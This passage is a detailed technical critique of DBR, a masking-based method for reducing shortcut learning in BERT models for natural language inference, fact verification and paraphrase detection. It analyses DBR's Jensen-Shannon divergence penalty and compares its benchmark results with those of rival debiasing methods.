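If random tokens give the bias-only model about the same accuracy as selected ones, the accuracy comes from the context. If its accuracy stays far above chance with context-free embeddings, the tokens themselves predict the label. The selected tokens would have to be ranked by their contribution to the predicted label, because ranking them by their contribution to the true label, as DBR does, lets the correct answer influence which tokens the model sees.

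*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes a related check for small classifiers that read encodings. The check assigns random labels to words, so a classifier can succeed only by learning the assignments. It would show whether the bias-only model is memorising words, but with about 111 updates, memorisation seems less likely than leakage from the context.

Methods that limit the input beforehand do not have this problem. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples on which a hypothesis-only model is confident. That model receives only the hypothesis, so its confidence cannot depend on the premise.

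If DBR's encodings do represent the whole pair, its shortcut degree mostly measures how confident the identification model is in its answer. DBR would then be most likely to mask examples that are easy or memorised, whether or not they contain a shortcut. He et al. deliberately used a similar measure, treating every example on which a fine-tuned BERT had a confidence above 0.9 as a possible shortcut case. On FEVER, over 90% of ordinary examples and around 80% of those in the challenge sets passed this threshold, so high confidence is weak evidence that an example contains a shortcut. Their method nevertheless raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.1%, so a confidence score can be useful even if it does not measure shortcuts specifically.

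### Hard masking and soft masking

Li and colleagues compare soft masking, which uses the shortcut degree as a probability, with hard masking, which masks the three tokens in every example.

| Test set | Hard masking | Soft masking |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| FEVER development set | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| FEVER-Symmetric v1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |

Soft masking does better on all three. The gap on HANS is about one standard deviation across training runs of ordinary BERT, so it could easily be chance. The FEVER development set has 16,664 pairs, so a one-point gap is too large to come from the choice of test pairs, though it could still come from the random seed.

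The gap is largest on FEVER-Symmetric, where hard masking, which masks every example and penalises the change, scores the same as unmodified BERT. The gap of 4.1 points corresponds to 29 pairs if the set has 712, as Li and colleagues say. This is more than I would expect from sampling alone, but the baseline is 2.8 points below the one in *Mind the Trade-off*.

The larger gap on FEVER is consistent with the reason for soft masking. If fewer FEVER examples have a shortcut among their top three tokens, hard masking should remove more real evidence from FEVER than from MNLI.

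However, soft masking changes both how many examples DBR masks and which ones. Masking fewer examples might help even if they were chosen at random. To separate the two effects, one could mask every example with the same probability, equal to the average shortcut degree. If this did as well as soft masking, DBR would not need the bias-only model.

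## The divergence penalty and what it rewards

After the draw, DBR has two versions of each sentence pair: the original, and a copy in which mask tokens may have replaced the shortcut tokens. The final model processes both, and training minimises

*L* = −log *p*(*y*) + *λ* × JSD(*p*, *q*)

Here *p* is the model's output distribution on the original, *q* is its output distribution on the copy, and *p*(*y*) is the probability *p* gives to the correct label. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is the divergence penalty, which uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure how far apart the two outputs are. The weight *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. Li and colleagues use 1.5 for MNLI and QQP and 3 for FEVER, and report no results for other values.

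Training uses the correct label only for the original input. The masked copy affects training only through the penalty, which pushes the model's outputs for the two inputs closer together, whatever those outputs are.

### How the penalty measures a difference

The Jensen-Shannon divergence builds on an older measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ), summed over the labels *k*

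The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but it depends on their order. For the outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), it is 0.55 if the first is *p* and 0.75 if the second is. It also has no upper limit. If *p* gives a label a high probability, the divergence keeps growing as *q*'s probability for that label approaches zero.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each output with the average of the two, *m* = (*p* + *q*) / 2:

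JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

The divergence is symmetric in *p* and *q*, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693. Each entry of *m* is at least half the matching entry of *p*, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 2 and KL(*p* ‖ *m*) is at most ln 2. The same holds for *q*. The divergence reaches ln 2 only when no label has positive probability in both outputs, for example if the model is certain of "contradiction" with "not" in place and certain of "entailment" without it.

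Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, describe the divergence in terms of information. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two outputs, then draws a label from it at random. The divergence is the average amount of information the label gives about the toss. It is zero when the outputs are identical. When they have no label in common, the label identifies the result of the toss, so the divergence is one bit, or ln 2 in natural logarithms.

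The cap limits what the penalty can add to an example's loss to 1.04 when *λ* is 1.5 and 2.08 when it is 3. Cross-entropy has no cap, and exceeds these amounts once the probability of the correct label falls below 0.35 and 0.125 respectively. The cap seems sensible for DBR, which sometimes masks real evidence. When it does, the output should change a great deal, and the cap limits how much that example can distort training.

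### One example at both weights

Take a pair whose correct label is the first of three, and compare two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the original | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Output on the masked copy | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.357 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.148 | 0.0055 |
| Total loss, *λ* = 1.5 | 0.328 | 0.365 |
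| Total loss, *λ* = 3 | 0.551 | 0.373 |

Model A is more confident in the right answer but depends heavily on the masked tokens, while model B is less confident and its predictions change little when those tokens are masked. Model A has the lower total loss at the penalty weight *λ* for MNLI, and model B has the lower total loss at the weight for FEVER. Their losses are equal when *λ* is about 1.76.

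Soft masking lowers the penalty's average weight. If DBR masks either all three tokens or none, and we ignore dropout, the penalty applies in a share of the epochs equal to the example's shortcut degree, so its average weight is *λ* times that degree. On FEVER, model B then has the lower average loss only if the shortcut degree is above 0.59. On MNLI, model A has the lower loss at any shortcut degree.

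### Two ways to lower the penalty

Model A can remove its penalty by learning to find the answer in the remaining words. Its output on the copy would become (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the divergence would be zero, and the cross-entropy would stay at 0.105. Model A can also remove the penalty by becoming less confident on the original. If its output there became (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), the divergence would again be zero, but the cross-entropy would rise to 0.916.

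The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on the distance between the outputs, but cross-entropy is lower in the first. So when the remaining words contain the answer and the model can learn to use them, the total loss is lower for the behaviour that Li and colleagues want.

Often the remaining words will not contain enough evidence to identify the label. Suppose they cannot move the masked output from (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). With cross-entropy alone, the best output on the original would put nearly all the probability on the correct label. Adding the penalty lowers the best probability for that label to about 0.89 when *λ* is 1.5 and about 0.77 when it is 3. The loss therefore rewards lower confidence even when the masked words are sound evidence and certainty would be justified.

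A model can become less confident without changing its answers. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.77 instead of 0.99, it still predicts that label, and it may still do so because of the word "not". Li and colleagues found that confidence fell after DBR training, but this could happen whether or not the model changed what it relies on.

A higher probability on the masked copy does not prove that the model understands the text either, because the remaining words may contain another shortcut. If DBR masks "not", the model could use the length of the hypothesis instead. It could also memorise the answers, since it sees every training pair 12 times.

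A model can most easily get a penalty of zero on every example by giving the same output for all inputs, but cross-entropy makes this a poor solution. With three equally common labels, the best constant output assigns each a probability of 1/3 and has a loss of 1.10, about three times the total loss of either model at *λ* = 1.5.

Small improvements on a constant output also add little to the penalty. Raising the correct label's probability on the original from 0.333 to 0.343 lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.03, while the penalty at *λ* = 3 rises by less than 0.0002, even if the masked output does not change. For small gaps, the penalty grows with the square of the gap, while the cross-entropy falls roughly in proportion to it. So no finite *λ* makes a constant output optimal, as long as the inputs carry some information about the label.

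### Pairing sentences that differ in one word

Researchers had used penalties like this for several years before DBR. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) wanted a toxic-comment classifier to treat identity groups alike. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability.

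Counterfactual logit pairing copies each training comment that contains an identity word and replaces that word with a different one chosen at random. It then penalises the absolute difference between the model's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) for the original and the copy. As in DBR, only the original comment contributes a label.

A difference in logits has no upper limit and gives much more weight than Jensen-Shannon divergence to changes in probabilities near 0 or 1. Moving a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the logit by 2.3, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two outputs is only 0.002.

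Garg and colleagues trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and measured the average change in predicted probability when they swapped identity words in non-toxic comments from another forum. With a penalty weight of 5, the average change fell from 0.140 to 0.002. When they instead added the altered copies to the training data with the original labels, it fell only to 0.127. The penalty directly penalises such changes in prediction, and it reduced them far more than the extra data did. Overall performance hardly differed between the methods.

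But equal scores aren't necessarily good scores. With the penalty, the sentences about gay and straight people both received a toxicity of 0.14. When Garg and colleagues instead replaced every identity word with the same placeholder, both received 0.61. The gap is zero in both cases, but only 0.14 is a reasonable score for a harmless sentence.

The penalty also caused errors on comments in which the identity word mattered. Among toxic test comments containing identity words, the model trained with a penalty weight of 5 missed 83 that the baseline had caught, and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the researchers judged that a different identity word could have changed the correct label in 27 of the 83 and in none of the 20.

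Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where swapping the group should rarely change the label. The average change on toxic comments still fell, from 0.241 to 0.029. The model had learned nearly identical vectors for the identity words, so it could no longer tell them apart in any comment.

Soft masking could have a similar problem. DBR spares examples with a low shortcut degree, but a model that learns to ignore "not" in other examples may ignore it in these too. The effect could be weaker in BERT, where a word's vector depends on its context, than in the simpler convolutional network that Garg and colleagues used.

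### Random alterations

AugMix brought the Jensen-Shannon penalty to image classification. Its loss has the same form as DBR's, except that it compares the original with two altered copies instead of one. Each copy is a random blend of the original image and transformed versions of it, such as rotated or shifted ones. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which reuses the method, gives the penalty's weight as 12, much higher than in DBR.

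Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original with only one altered copy, as DBR does, worked less well than using more. A version of DBR with two copies, each with its own random draw, would be easy to test but would need a third pass through the model for every example.

*A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Data Augmentation Approach for Natural Language Understanding* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to text. Its method, Cutoff, sets part of the input embeddings to zero, which removes random tokens, random embedding dimensions across all tokens, or an unbroken span of words. Besides applying the Jensen-Shannon penalty, Cutoff trains on the altered copies with the original label, which DBR does not do.

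Labelling the masked copies penalises low confidence more heavily, because it then raises two cross-entropy terms. The label on the masked copy would add 0.916 to model A's loss and 0.511 to model B's, and model B would then have the lower total even without a divergence penalty. However, if the masked words were the only evidence for the answer, the model has to guess or memorise it.

Experiments on both methods remove the penalty but keep the altered inputs. The AugMix rows give error rates on images with corruptions such as noise and blur, so lower is better. BLEU scores a translation by its similarity to reference translations, and higher is better.

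| Method and test | Ordinary training | Altered inputs, no penalty | Altered inputs and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, CIFAR-10-C (error) | 26.9% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| AugMix, CIFAR-100-C (error) | 53.3% | 39.8% | 35.9% |
| Cutoff with spans, MNLI (accuracy) | 87.6% | 88.21% | 88.36% |
| Cutoff, German to English (BLEU) | 34.4 | 36.7 | 37.6 |

The penalty accounts for 12% to 28% of the gain in these rows, and the altered inputs account for the rest. On MNLI, the penalty adds 0.15 points, or about 15 sentence pairs, which could easily be chance. MNLI accuracy peaked at a penalty weight of 1 and fell to 88.12% at a weight of 3, slightly below the result without a penalty.

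These results suggest that some of DBR's gain could come from exposure to masked inputs rather than from the penalty. The comparison is inexact, however, because DBR does not train on labelled copies. Without the penalty, its masked copies would have no effect.

Shen and colleagues justify their penalty with a result from learning theory. As they state it, the probability that two predictions disagree is at least as large as the error rate of either one, so reducing disagreement should reduce errors. This bound cannot hold without further conditions. If a model always answers "entailment", its predictions for the same example never disagree, yet it is wrong on two thirds of a balanced three-label test set. The result comes from work on predictors that see separate views of the same example, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the views they use overlap.

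The choice of what to remove also matters. Cutoff worked best on MNLI when it removed about 10% of the sentence as a span or 15% as separate tokens. Removing more brought smaller gains, which Shen and colleagues attribute to altered copies that no longer fit their labels. DBR removes only three tokens, but they are the ones that most influence the prediction, so it is more likely than random deletion to remove the evidence for the label.

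### The same input twice

*R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) runs each unchanged input through the model twice, with dropout switching off different parts of the network each time. It trains on the correct label in both passes and penalises the KL divergence between the two predicted distributions, averaged over both directions.

On GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI and QQP, R-Drop raised BERT's average score from 82.85 to 84.06 and its MNLI accuracy from 83.8% to 85.5%. These results are in-domain, so they do not show whether the model relies less on shortcuts.

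DBR's penalty works much like R-Drop's on the copies that soft masking leaves unmasked, provided that dropout differs between the two passes. This similarity probably does not explain much of DBR's effect on MNLI, where DBR's in-domain accuracy is no higher than ordinary BERT's. But masking could have cancelled a gain, and R-Drop also benefits from using the label twice. Fine-tuning BERT with R-Drop and testing it on HANS would show how much robustness this kind of penalty produces without masking.

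The weights of the two methods are not directly comparable, because R-Drop's divergence is about four times DBR's Jensen-Shannon divergence when the outputs are close. For model B, the values are 0.022 and 0.0055. But R-Drop also adds two cross-entropy terms where DBR has one, which halves the relative weight of its penalty. Liang and colleagues chose weights between 0.1 and 1 for the GLUE tasks, which correspond to roughly 0.2 to 2 in DBR. DBR's weight of 1.5 for MNLI and QQP is within that range, and its weight of 3 for FEVER is above it.

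Liang and colleagues also measured how the weight affected results on German-to-English translation. The BLEU score was 34.64 without R-Drop, 36.05 with a weight of 1, 37.25 with 5, and 36.95 with 10. They conclude that the best weight depends on how easily a model overfits the task. DBR may also need tuning for each dataset, and the choice of tuning data matters because in-domain accuracy would not reveal a weight that is too low to reduce shortcut reliance.

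### Auto-Debias

Li and colleagues say Auto-Debias inspired them to bring the two outputs closer together. Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022) developed Auto-Debias to reduce social stereotypes in pre-trained models such as BERT. For example, BERT completes "The man had a job as" with "manager", but completes the same sentence about a woman with "receptionist".

Auto-Debias has two stages:

1. It searches for short strings of words that make the model's predictions for the blank differ as much as possible between paired words such as "he" and "she". The Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated over a list of stereotype words, measures the difference.
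2. It fine-tunes the model to minimise the same divergence on the strings it found.

Guo and colleagues tested the result with SEAT, which measures how strongly a model associates words for men and women with stereotyped words, such as those for career and family. A score of zero means no difference between the genders. The average size of the gender effect fell from 0.35 to 0.14 for BERT and from 0.67 to 0.20 for RoBERTa, but one of BERT's six scores rose from 0.25 to 0.28.

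On a second test, CrowS-Pairs, an unbiased model should prefer the stereotyped sentence in 50% of the pairs. BERT's rate fell from 57.6% to 54.9%. The rate for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fell from 56.9% to 47.9%, below the 50% target.

DBR takes the idea of aligning two outputs from Auto-Debias, which swaps one word for its counterpart. The swap leaves the sentence complete, and the ideal prediction for a job should not depend on "he" or "she". DBR instead deletes words, which can leave the sentence incomplete, and the right answer may well depend on the missing words.

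DBR also adds a cross-entropy term. The Auto-Debias loss uses no labels, so a model could minimise it perfectly by predicting the same words after every prompt. The cross-entropy term guards against this during DBR's training. Without it, Guo and colleagues had to check separately that the Auto-Debias model still worked, and they report that its language understanding on GLUE did not decline.

### Requiring uncertainty instead of agreement

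*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) also hides influential words, but it does not require the model to give the same answer without them. The paper gives the example of a classifier that learns to recognise texts about the company Apple by the word "apple". It would wrongly accept a sentence about eating an apple, and might miss one about the company's chief executive that does not contain the word.

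Their method first selects one list of keywords for all the classes together (20 keywords if there are two classes), mainly by how much attention an ordinarily fine-tuned model pays to them. It then adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss:

- **Reconstruction.** MASKER hides each keyword in a text with a probability of 50% and trains the model to recover the hidden words from the rest.
- **Uncertainty.** MASKER hides each of the other words with a probability of 90% and penalises the KL divergence between the model's output and equal probabilities for all classes.

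Suppose that "not" is a keyword in natural language inference. DBR would mask it and push the model towards the label it gave before masking. MASKER would train the model to predict the missing "not" from the other words, which preserves the word's connection to the meaning of the sentence pair. It would also train the model not to answer "contradiction" based on "not" alone when most of the other words are removed.

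Before weighting, the uncertainty penalty for such a fragment is 0.93 if the output is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and 0.009 if it is (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). Lower confidence is appropriate because the fragment does not contain enough information. The model can still be certain on a complete text, whereas DBR's penalty can lower its confidence there.

Moon and colleagues tested whether sentiment classifiers transfer between kinds of review. A BERT model trained on food reviews scored 67.6% on short film reviews after ordinary fine-tuning and 80.0% with MASKER. Accuracy on longer film reviews rose from 77.3% to 85.6%, and accuracy on food reviews stayed at 96.5%. They also report that training on keyword-masked texts with the original labels worked less well than reconstruction.

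The choice of keywords mattered less than the method's design suggests. For the model trained on food reviews, each of the two terms, used alone, did better with random keywords than with keywords selected by attention. On the short film reviews, for example, reconstruction scored 78.8% with random keywords and 75.6% with selected ones. Selected keywords were better for reconstruction in the other four combinations of training and test data, by 0.2 to 12 points. At least some of the benefit therefore comes from hiding words in general, whether or not they are shortcuts.

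## Accuracy gained and lost on three tasks

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT-base for 12 epochs on each task's full training set. They compared DBR with ordinary fine-tuning and eight other methods for reducing shortcut reliance. Soft masking beat hard masking on every test, so the DBR scores here are for soft masking. For MNLI, they used the "mismatched" development set, whose texts come from sources not found in the training data.

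| Test | BERT-base | DBR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 84.5 | 84.5 | 0 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 68.6 | +6.2 |
| MNLI-hard | 77.0 | 78.8 | +1.8 |
| FEVER development set | 85.6 | 86.4 | +0.8 |
| FEVER-Symmetric v1 | 55.1 | 59.2 | +4.1 |
| FEVER-Symmetric v2 | 63.1 | 66.4 | +3.3 |
| QQP development set | 91.0 | 90.7 | −0.3 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.8 | +8.3 |

DBR raised accuracy on all five out-of-domain test sets. In-domain accuracy fell only on QQP, where the model misclassified about 120 more of the 40,430 question pairs.

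The model still fails on most of the pairs where the shortcut misleads. If it gets nearly all the true entailments in HANS right, its total accuracy of 68.6% means it gets about 37% of the non-entailments right, up from 25%. On PAWS, if it still recognises about 97% of the duplicates, its accuracy on the non-duplicates rose from about 10% to 21%. The figures for non-entailments and non-duplicates are estimates, because Li and colleagues report only the totals.

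The overall HANS score also doesn't show which kinds of sentence pair improved. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% by lowering the model's confidence on easy examples. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% when the hypothesis was an unbroken string of words from the premise, and from 57.9% to 67.2% when it was a whole clause. When the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words, accuracy rose only from 72.4% to 73.3%. So a method can gain 8 points on HANS while barely improving at using word order, and DBR's 6.2-point gain could have a similar explanation.

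### The eight rival methods

Five of the competing methods use a weak model to find examples that a model can solve with a shortcut. Suppose the weak model gives the correct label for one MNLI pair a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each.

Example reweighting multiplies each example's loss by 1 minus the weak model's probability for the correct label. If that probability is 0.90, the loss is multiplied by 0.10, and if it is 0.05, the loss is multiplied by 0.95.

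Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label and rescales the results to sum to 1. Training applies the loss to this combined output but updates only the main model, which makes predictions alone at test time. If the main model gives every label a probability of 1/3, the combined output is already 0.90 for the correct label. The loss is then 0.105 instead of 1.10, so the main model learns little from this pair.

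Learned-Mixin, from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), is a version of product of experts that learns how much weight to give the weak model's output for each example. The main model could remove the weak model's influence by setting that weight to zero, so the loss includes a penalty when the weak model's weighted output is close to uniform. Li and colleagues use the name Modeling Bias for another method from the same family, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues published in 2020.

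Confidence regularisation keeps every example at full weight but trains on less certain targets. A teacher model, fine-tuned in the usual way, predicts label probabilities for each pair, and the method flattens them more when the weak model does well on that pair. If the teacher and the weak model both output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the new target is (0.40, 0.30, 0.30).

The other three methods differ more from one another:

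- Soft label encoding, by He and colleagues, uses a teacher model to score how much each example depends on shortcuts. It adds a dummy class to the labels to hold this score and lowers the target for the correct label accordingly.
- Debiasing masks, by Meissner and colleagues, prune the network. They switch off some of its connections and leave the input words alone.
- DCT, from *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022), uses contrastive learning, which pulls the internal vectors of some examples together and pushes others apart. It chooses these examples so that the vectors carry less information about spurious features.

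The first four columns of scores are out-of-domain, and the last three are in-domain.

| Method | HANS | Symm. v1 | Symm. v2 | PAWS | MNLI dev | FEVER dev | QQP dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example reweighting | 68.6 | – | 65.6 | 57.4 | 81.4 | 87.2 | 85.2 |
| Product of experts | 68.5 | – | 65.3 | – | 80.7 | 85.4 | – |
| Confidence regularisation | 67.7 | – | 66.1 | 43.0 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
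| Learned-Mixin | 64.0 | 60.4 | 64.9 | 56.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| Modeling Bias | 64.7 | – | 66.3 | – | 84.2 | 86.5 | – |
| Soft label encoding | 68.1 | 60.3 | 66.9 | – | 81.2 | 87.5 | – |
| Debiasing masks | 68.7 | – | 64.9 | – | 81.8 | 84.6 | – |
| DCT | 68.3 | 63.3 | 68.4 | – | 84.2 | 87.1 | – |
| DBR | 68.6 | 59.2 | 66.4 | 41.8 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 90.7 |

Li and colleagues took the first three rows from *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, in which Utama and colleagues used a BERT trained on a small random sample as the weak model. These versions can therefore be used without knowing the shortcut beforehand.

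### What the gains cost in-domain

DBR compares best with other methods on MNLI. Five of them scored within half a point of it on HANS, but four of those five lost 2.7 to 3.8 points on the MNLI development set. Only DCT came close to DBR on both, gaining 5.9 points on HANS and losing 0.3 on MNLI.

Utama and colleagues found that most of the new errors product of experts makes on MNLI are on examples the weak model can solve. Those examples gave the main model little to learn from. When they added the weak model back at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to that of ordinary BERT, but HANS accuracy fell back. DBR avoids this problem because every original example contributes its full cross-entropy loss, however easy it is.

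The methods that gained the most accuracy on PAWS also lost the most on QQP, the in-domain test. Reweighting gained 23.9 points on PAWS, but its error rate on QQP rose from 9.0% to 14.8%. It is 15.6 points better than DBR on PAWS and 5.5 points worse on QQP, so it would give more correct answers overall only if more than about 26% of the question pairs resembled those in PAWS. Pairs of questions that share all their words but differ in meaning are very rare in QQP, so DBR seems the better choice for ordinary Quora questions.

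The large PAWS gains also come partly from a general shift towards answering "non-duplicate". When Utama and colleagues trained Learned-Mixin, accuracy on the PAWS non-duplicates rose from 9.8% to 51.7%, but accuracy on duplicates fell from 96.9% to 69.7% on PAWS and from 88.4% to 77.5% on ordinary QQP. Confidence regularisation caused a much smaller shift, with accuracy of 19.8% on the PAWS non-duplicates and 91.0% on the duplicates. DBR's overall PAWS accuracy is close to the total implied by those two figures, so it may behave similarly.

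Utama and colleagues suggest that QQP has too few examples without the overlap shortcut for their method to learn from. To check this, they added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data and tested on the remaining 10,000 or so. Ordinary BERT then reached 71.6%, and confidence regularisation raised this to 77.1%. Adding a small number of counterexamples thus helped more than any method in the DBR comparison did without them.

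Debiasing often did not reduce accuracy on FEVER. Li and colleagues cite DBR's gain of 0.8 points on the development set as evidence that soft masking helps the model represent the meaning of sentences. But five of the eight competing methods gained more on the same set without masking any words, and confidence regularisation gained 2.3 points. Something about training on FEVER seems to make many kinds of debiasing improve accuracy, so DBR's gain is weak evidence about masking in particular.

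### Where DBR ranks

Li and colleagues claim that DBR outperforms all the other techniques on HANS and MNLI-hard, but their HANS results do not support this. Debiasing masks score 68.7%, DBR and reweighting both score 68.6%, and product of experts scores 68.5%. These differences are much smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is fair to conclude that the four methods do equally well on HANS.

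Li and colleagues' choice of which versions of rival methods to compare also favours DBR. They left out a version of reweighting with annealing that Utama and colleagues tested. Annealing gradually gives the easy examples more of their weight back during training. This version scored 69.7% on HANS and, like DBR, needed no prior knowledge of the shortcut. Li and colleagues also left out versions of reweighting and confidence regularisation that target lexical overlap and scored 69.2% and 69.1% respectively, but this is reasonable because those versions require knowing the shortcut in advance.

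The comparison includes only one rival score on MNLI-hard, 76.8% for Modeling Bias, which is slightly below ordinary BERT. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues report 79.8% and 78.7% for product of experts on the two parts of MNLI-hard, using a weak model given only the hypothesis. Those scores are 3.0 and 2.8 points above their ordinary BERT, while DBR gained 1.8 points. The gains are more comparable than the scores because Utama and colleagues used the version of MNLI-hard drawn from the test data instead of the development data.

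DCT has the highest accuracy on both versions of FEVER-Symmetric, 4.1 and 2.0 points above DBR, and is also more accurate than DBR on the FEVER development set. DBR has the lowest score of the four methods with a result on version 1, and the lowest of the four scores on PAWS. DBR's strength is that it loses almost no in-domain accuracy. Its out-of-domain scores are ordinary for this group of methods, apart from its low scores on PAWS.

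All these out-of-domain sets target shortcuts researchers already knew. A model can do better on such a set and worse on other data for the same task. Utama and colleagues tested this by training on MNLI and evaluating on four other inference datasets. Confidence regularisation aimed at lexical overlap improved accuracy on two of them, by 1.2 and 1.4 points, and lowered it on the other two, by 0.5 and 0.6. The version without prior knowledge improved accuracy on all four, by 1.1 points on average. Li and colleagues did not test DBR this way.

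### How much could be chance

Li and colleagues give one score per test and do not report how scores vary across random seeds, which matters particularly for HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set, but accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

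The runs differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they divide into two groups on the HANS pairs with rearranged words. One group uses grammatical structure with some success, and the other treats a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the two groups' weights lie in separate low-loss regions. Ordinary training can end in either region, and MNLI accuracy does not indicate which.

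One run of DBR could therefore beat one run of ordinary BERT on HANS even if the method had no effect. How likely this is depends on the spread of the total score:

- In *Mind the Trade-off*, the standard deviation over five runs was 1.1 points for ordinary BERT and 1.2 for confidence regularisation. If DBR varies about as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and a gain of 6.2 points is very unlikely to be luck.
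- In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava found a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three runs of product of experts. If DBR varies that much, the difference has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and a gain of 6.2 could easily be luck.

The first case seems more likely. The three versions of DBR that Li and colleagues tested on HANS scored within 1.5 points of one another. If the standard deviation were 4 points, three runs would be that close only about 4% of the time.

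The baseline is a more serious problem. Li and colleagues do not explain where their BERT-base scores come from, and five of the scores match earlier papers to the first decimal place. He and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the DBR paper, report the same 84.5% on MNLI, 62.4% on HANS and 85.6% on FEVER. The 63.1% on FEVER-Symmetric v2 matches a result from Utama and colleagues, and the 33.5% on PAWS matches one from Zhang and colleagues. These matches suggest that at least part of the baseline comes from other experiments.

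In that case, the differences between DBR and BERT-base also reflect every other difference in training, such as the number of epochs. Li and colleagues had already trained a much better baseline, their identification model, on the same data and for the same number of epochs as DBR, with a somewhat larger batch size. Its HANS score would show how much of the 6.2 points comes from DBR.

DBR's apparent gains depend heavily on the baseline. Compared with the ordinary BERT in *Mind the Trade-off*, its gains on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric would shrink from 4.1 and 3.3 points to 1.3 and 2.0. On PAWS, DBR's 41.8% is below the 44.28% that Meissner and colleagues got from BERT without any debiasing. But on HANS, ordinary BERT scored only about 52.4% in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, 10 points below the baseline in the DBR comparison, and this difference between laboratories is larger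 than DBR's whole gain on that test.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Three newer papers report debiasing results on some of the same tests, but none compares against DBR. The table gives HANS accuracy for BERT-base, with standard deviations over runs where available.

| Experiment | Ordinary BERT | Method | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 62.4 | DBR | 68.6 |
| Utama and colleagues | 61.1 ± 1.1 | Product of experts | 69.2 ± 2.6 |
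| Utama and colleagues | 61.1 ± 1.1 | Confidence regularisation | 69.1 ± 1.2 |
| UNMASK | 52.4 | Product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1 |
| InterpoLL | 62.4 ± 1.3 | Product of experts | 69.7 ± 1.5 |
| InterpoLL | 62.4 ± 1.3 | Confidence regularisation | 71.9 ± 1.8 |
| InterpoLL | 62.4 ± 1.3 | InterpoLL | 75.6 ± 0.7 |
| MiMu | 61.5 | MiMu | 70.7 |

Product of experts has its lowest score in UNMASK but also its largest gain, 11.4 points. Ranking by final score would therefore give a different order from ranking by improvement, which is another reason to compare methods only within one experiment.

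Ravuru and Srivastava gave their weak model only the presence or absence of each confirmed shortcut pattern in a pair. Their best result with BERT on HANS was 65.0% ± 4.4, from a version of product of experts that also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and pattern. With or without this extra weighting, product of experts stayed within 1.2 points of ordinary BERT on MNLI. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa helped more than any of these methods. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning and 78.0% with product of experts.

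The methods ranked differently on different tasks. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the output layer, on data balanced so that each pattern occurs equally often with every label. It was no better than ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI and HANS, but it was the best method on toxic comments, where it raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of identity group and label from 59.0% to 71.8%. Product of experts reached 66.0%.

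Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, report that their method, InterpoLL, had higher out-of-domain accuracy on all three tasks than the nine rivals in their main comparison. It has three steps:

1. Train a small BERT in the ordinary way. Examples it gets right form the majority group, which probably follows the shortcuts, and examples it gets wrong form the minority group.
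2. For each majority example, pick a random minority example with the same label and blend their internal vectors. The minority example's share is a random number between 0 and 0.5.
3. Train the main model to predict the shared label from the blend.

For example, an entailment pair with high word overlap might take on up to half of the vector of an entailment pair with low overlap. This weakens overlap as a signal, while what the two pairs share stays strong. Unlike DBR, this method doesn't require deciding which words carry the shortcut.

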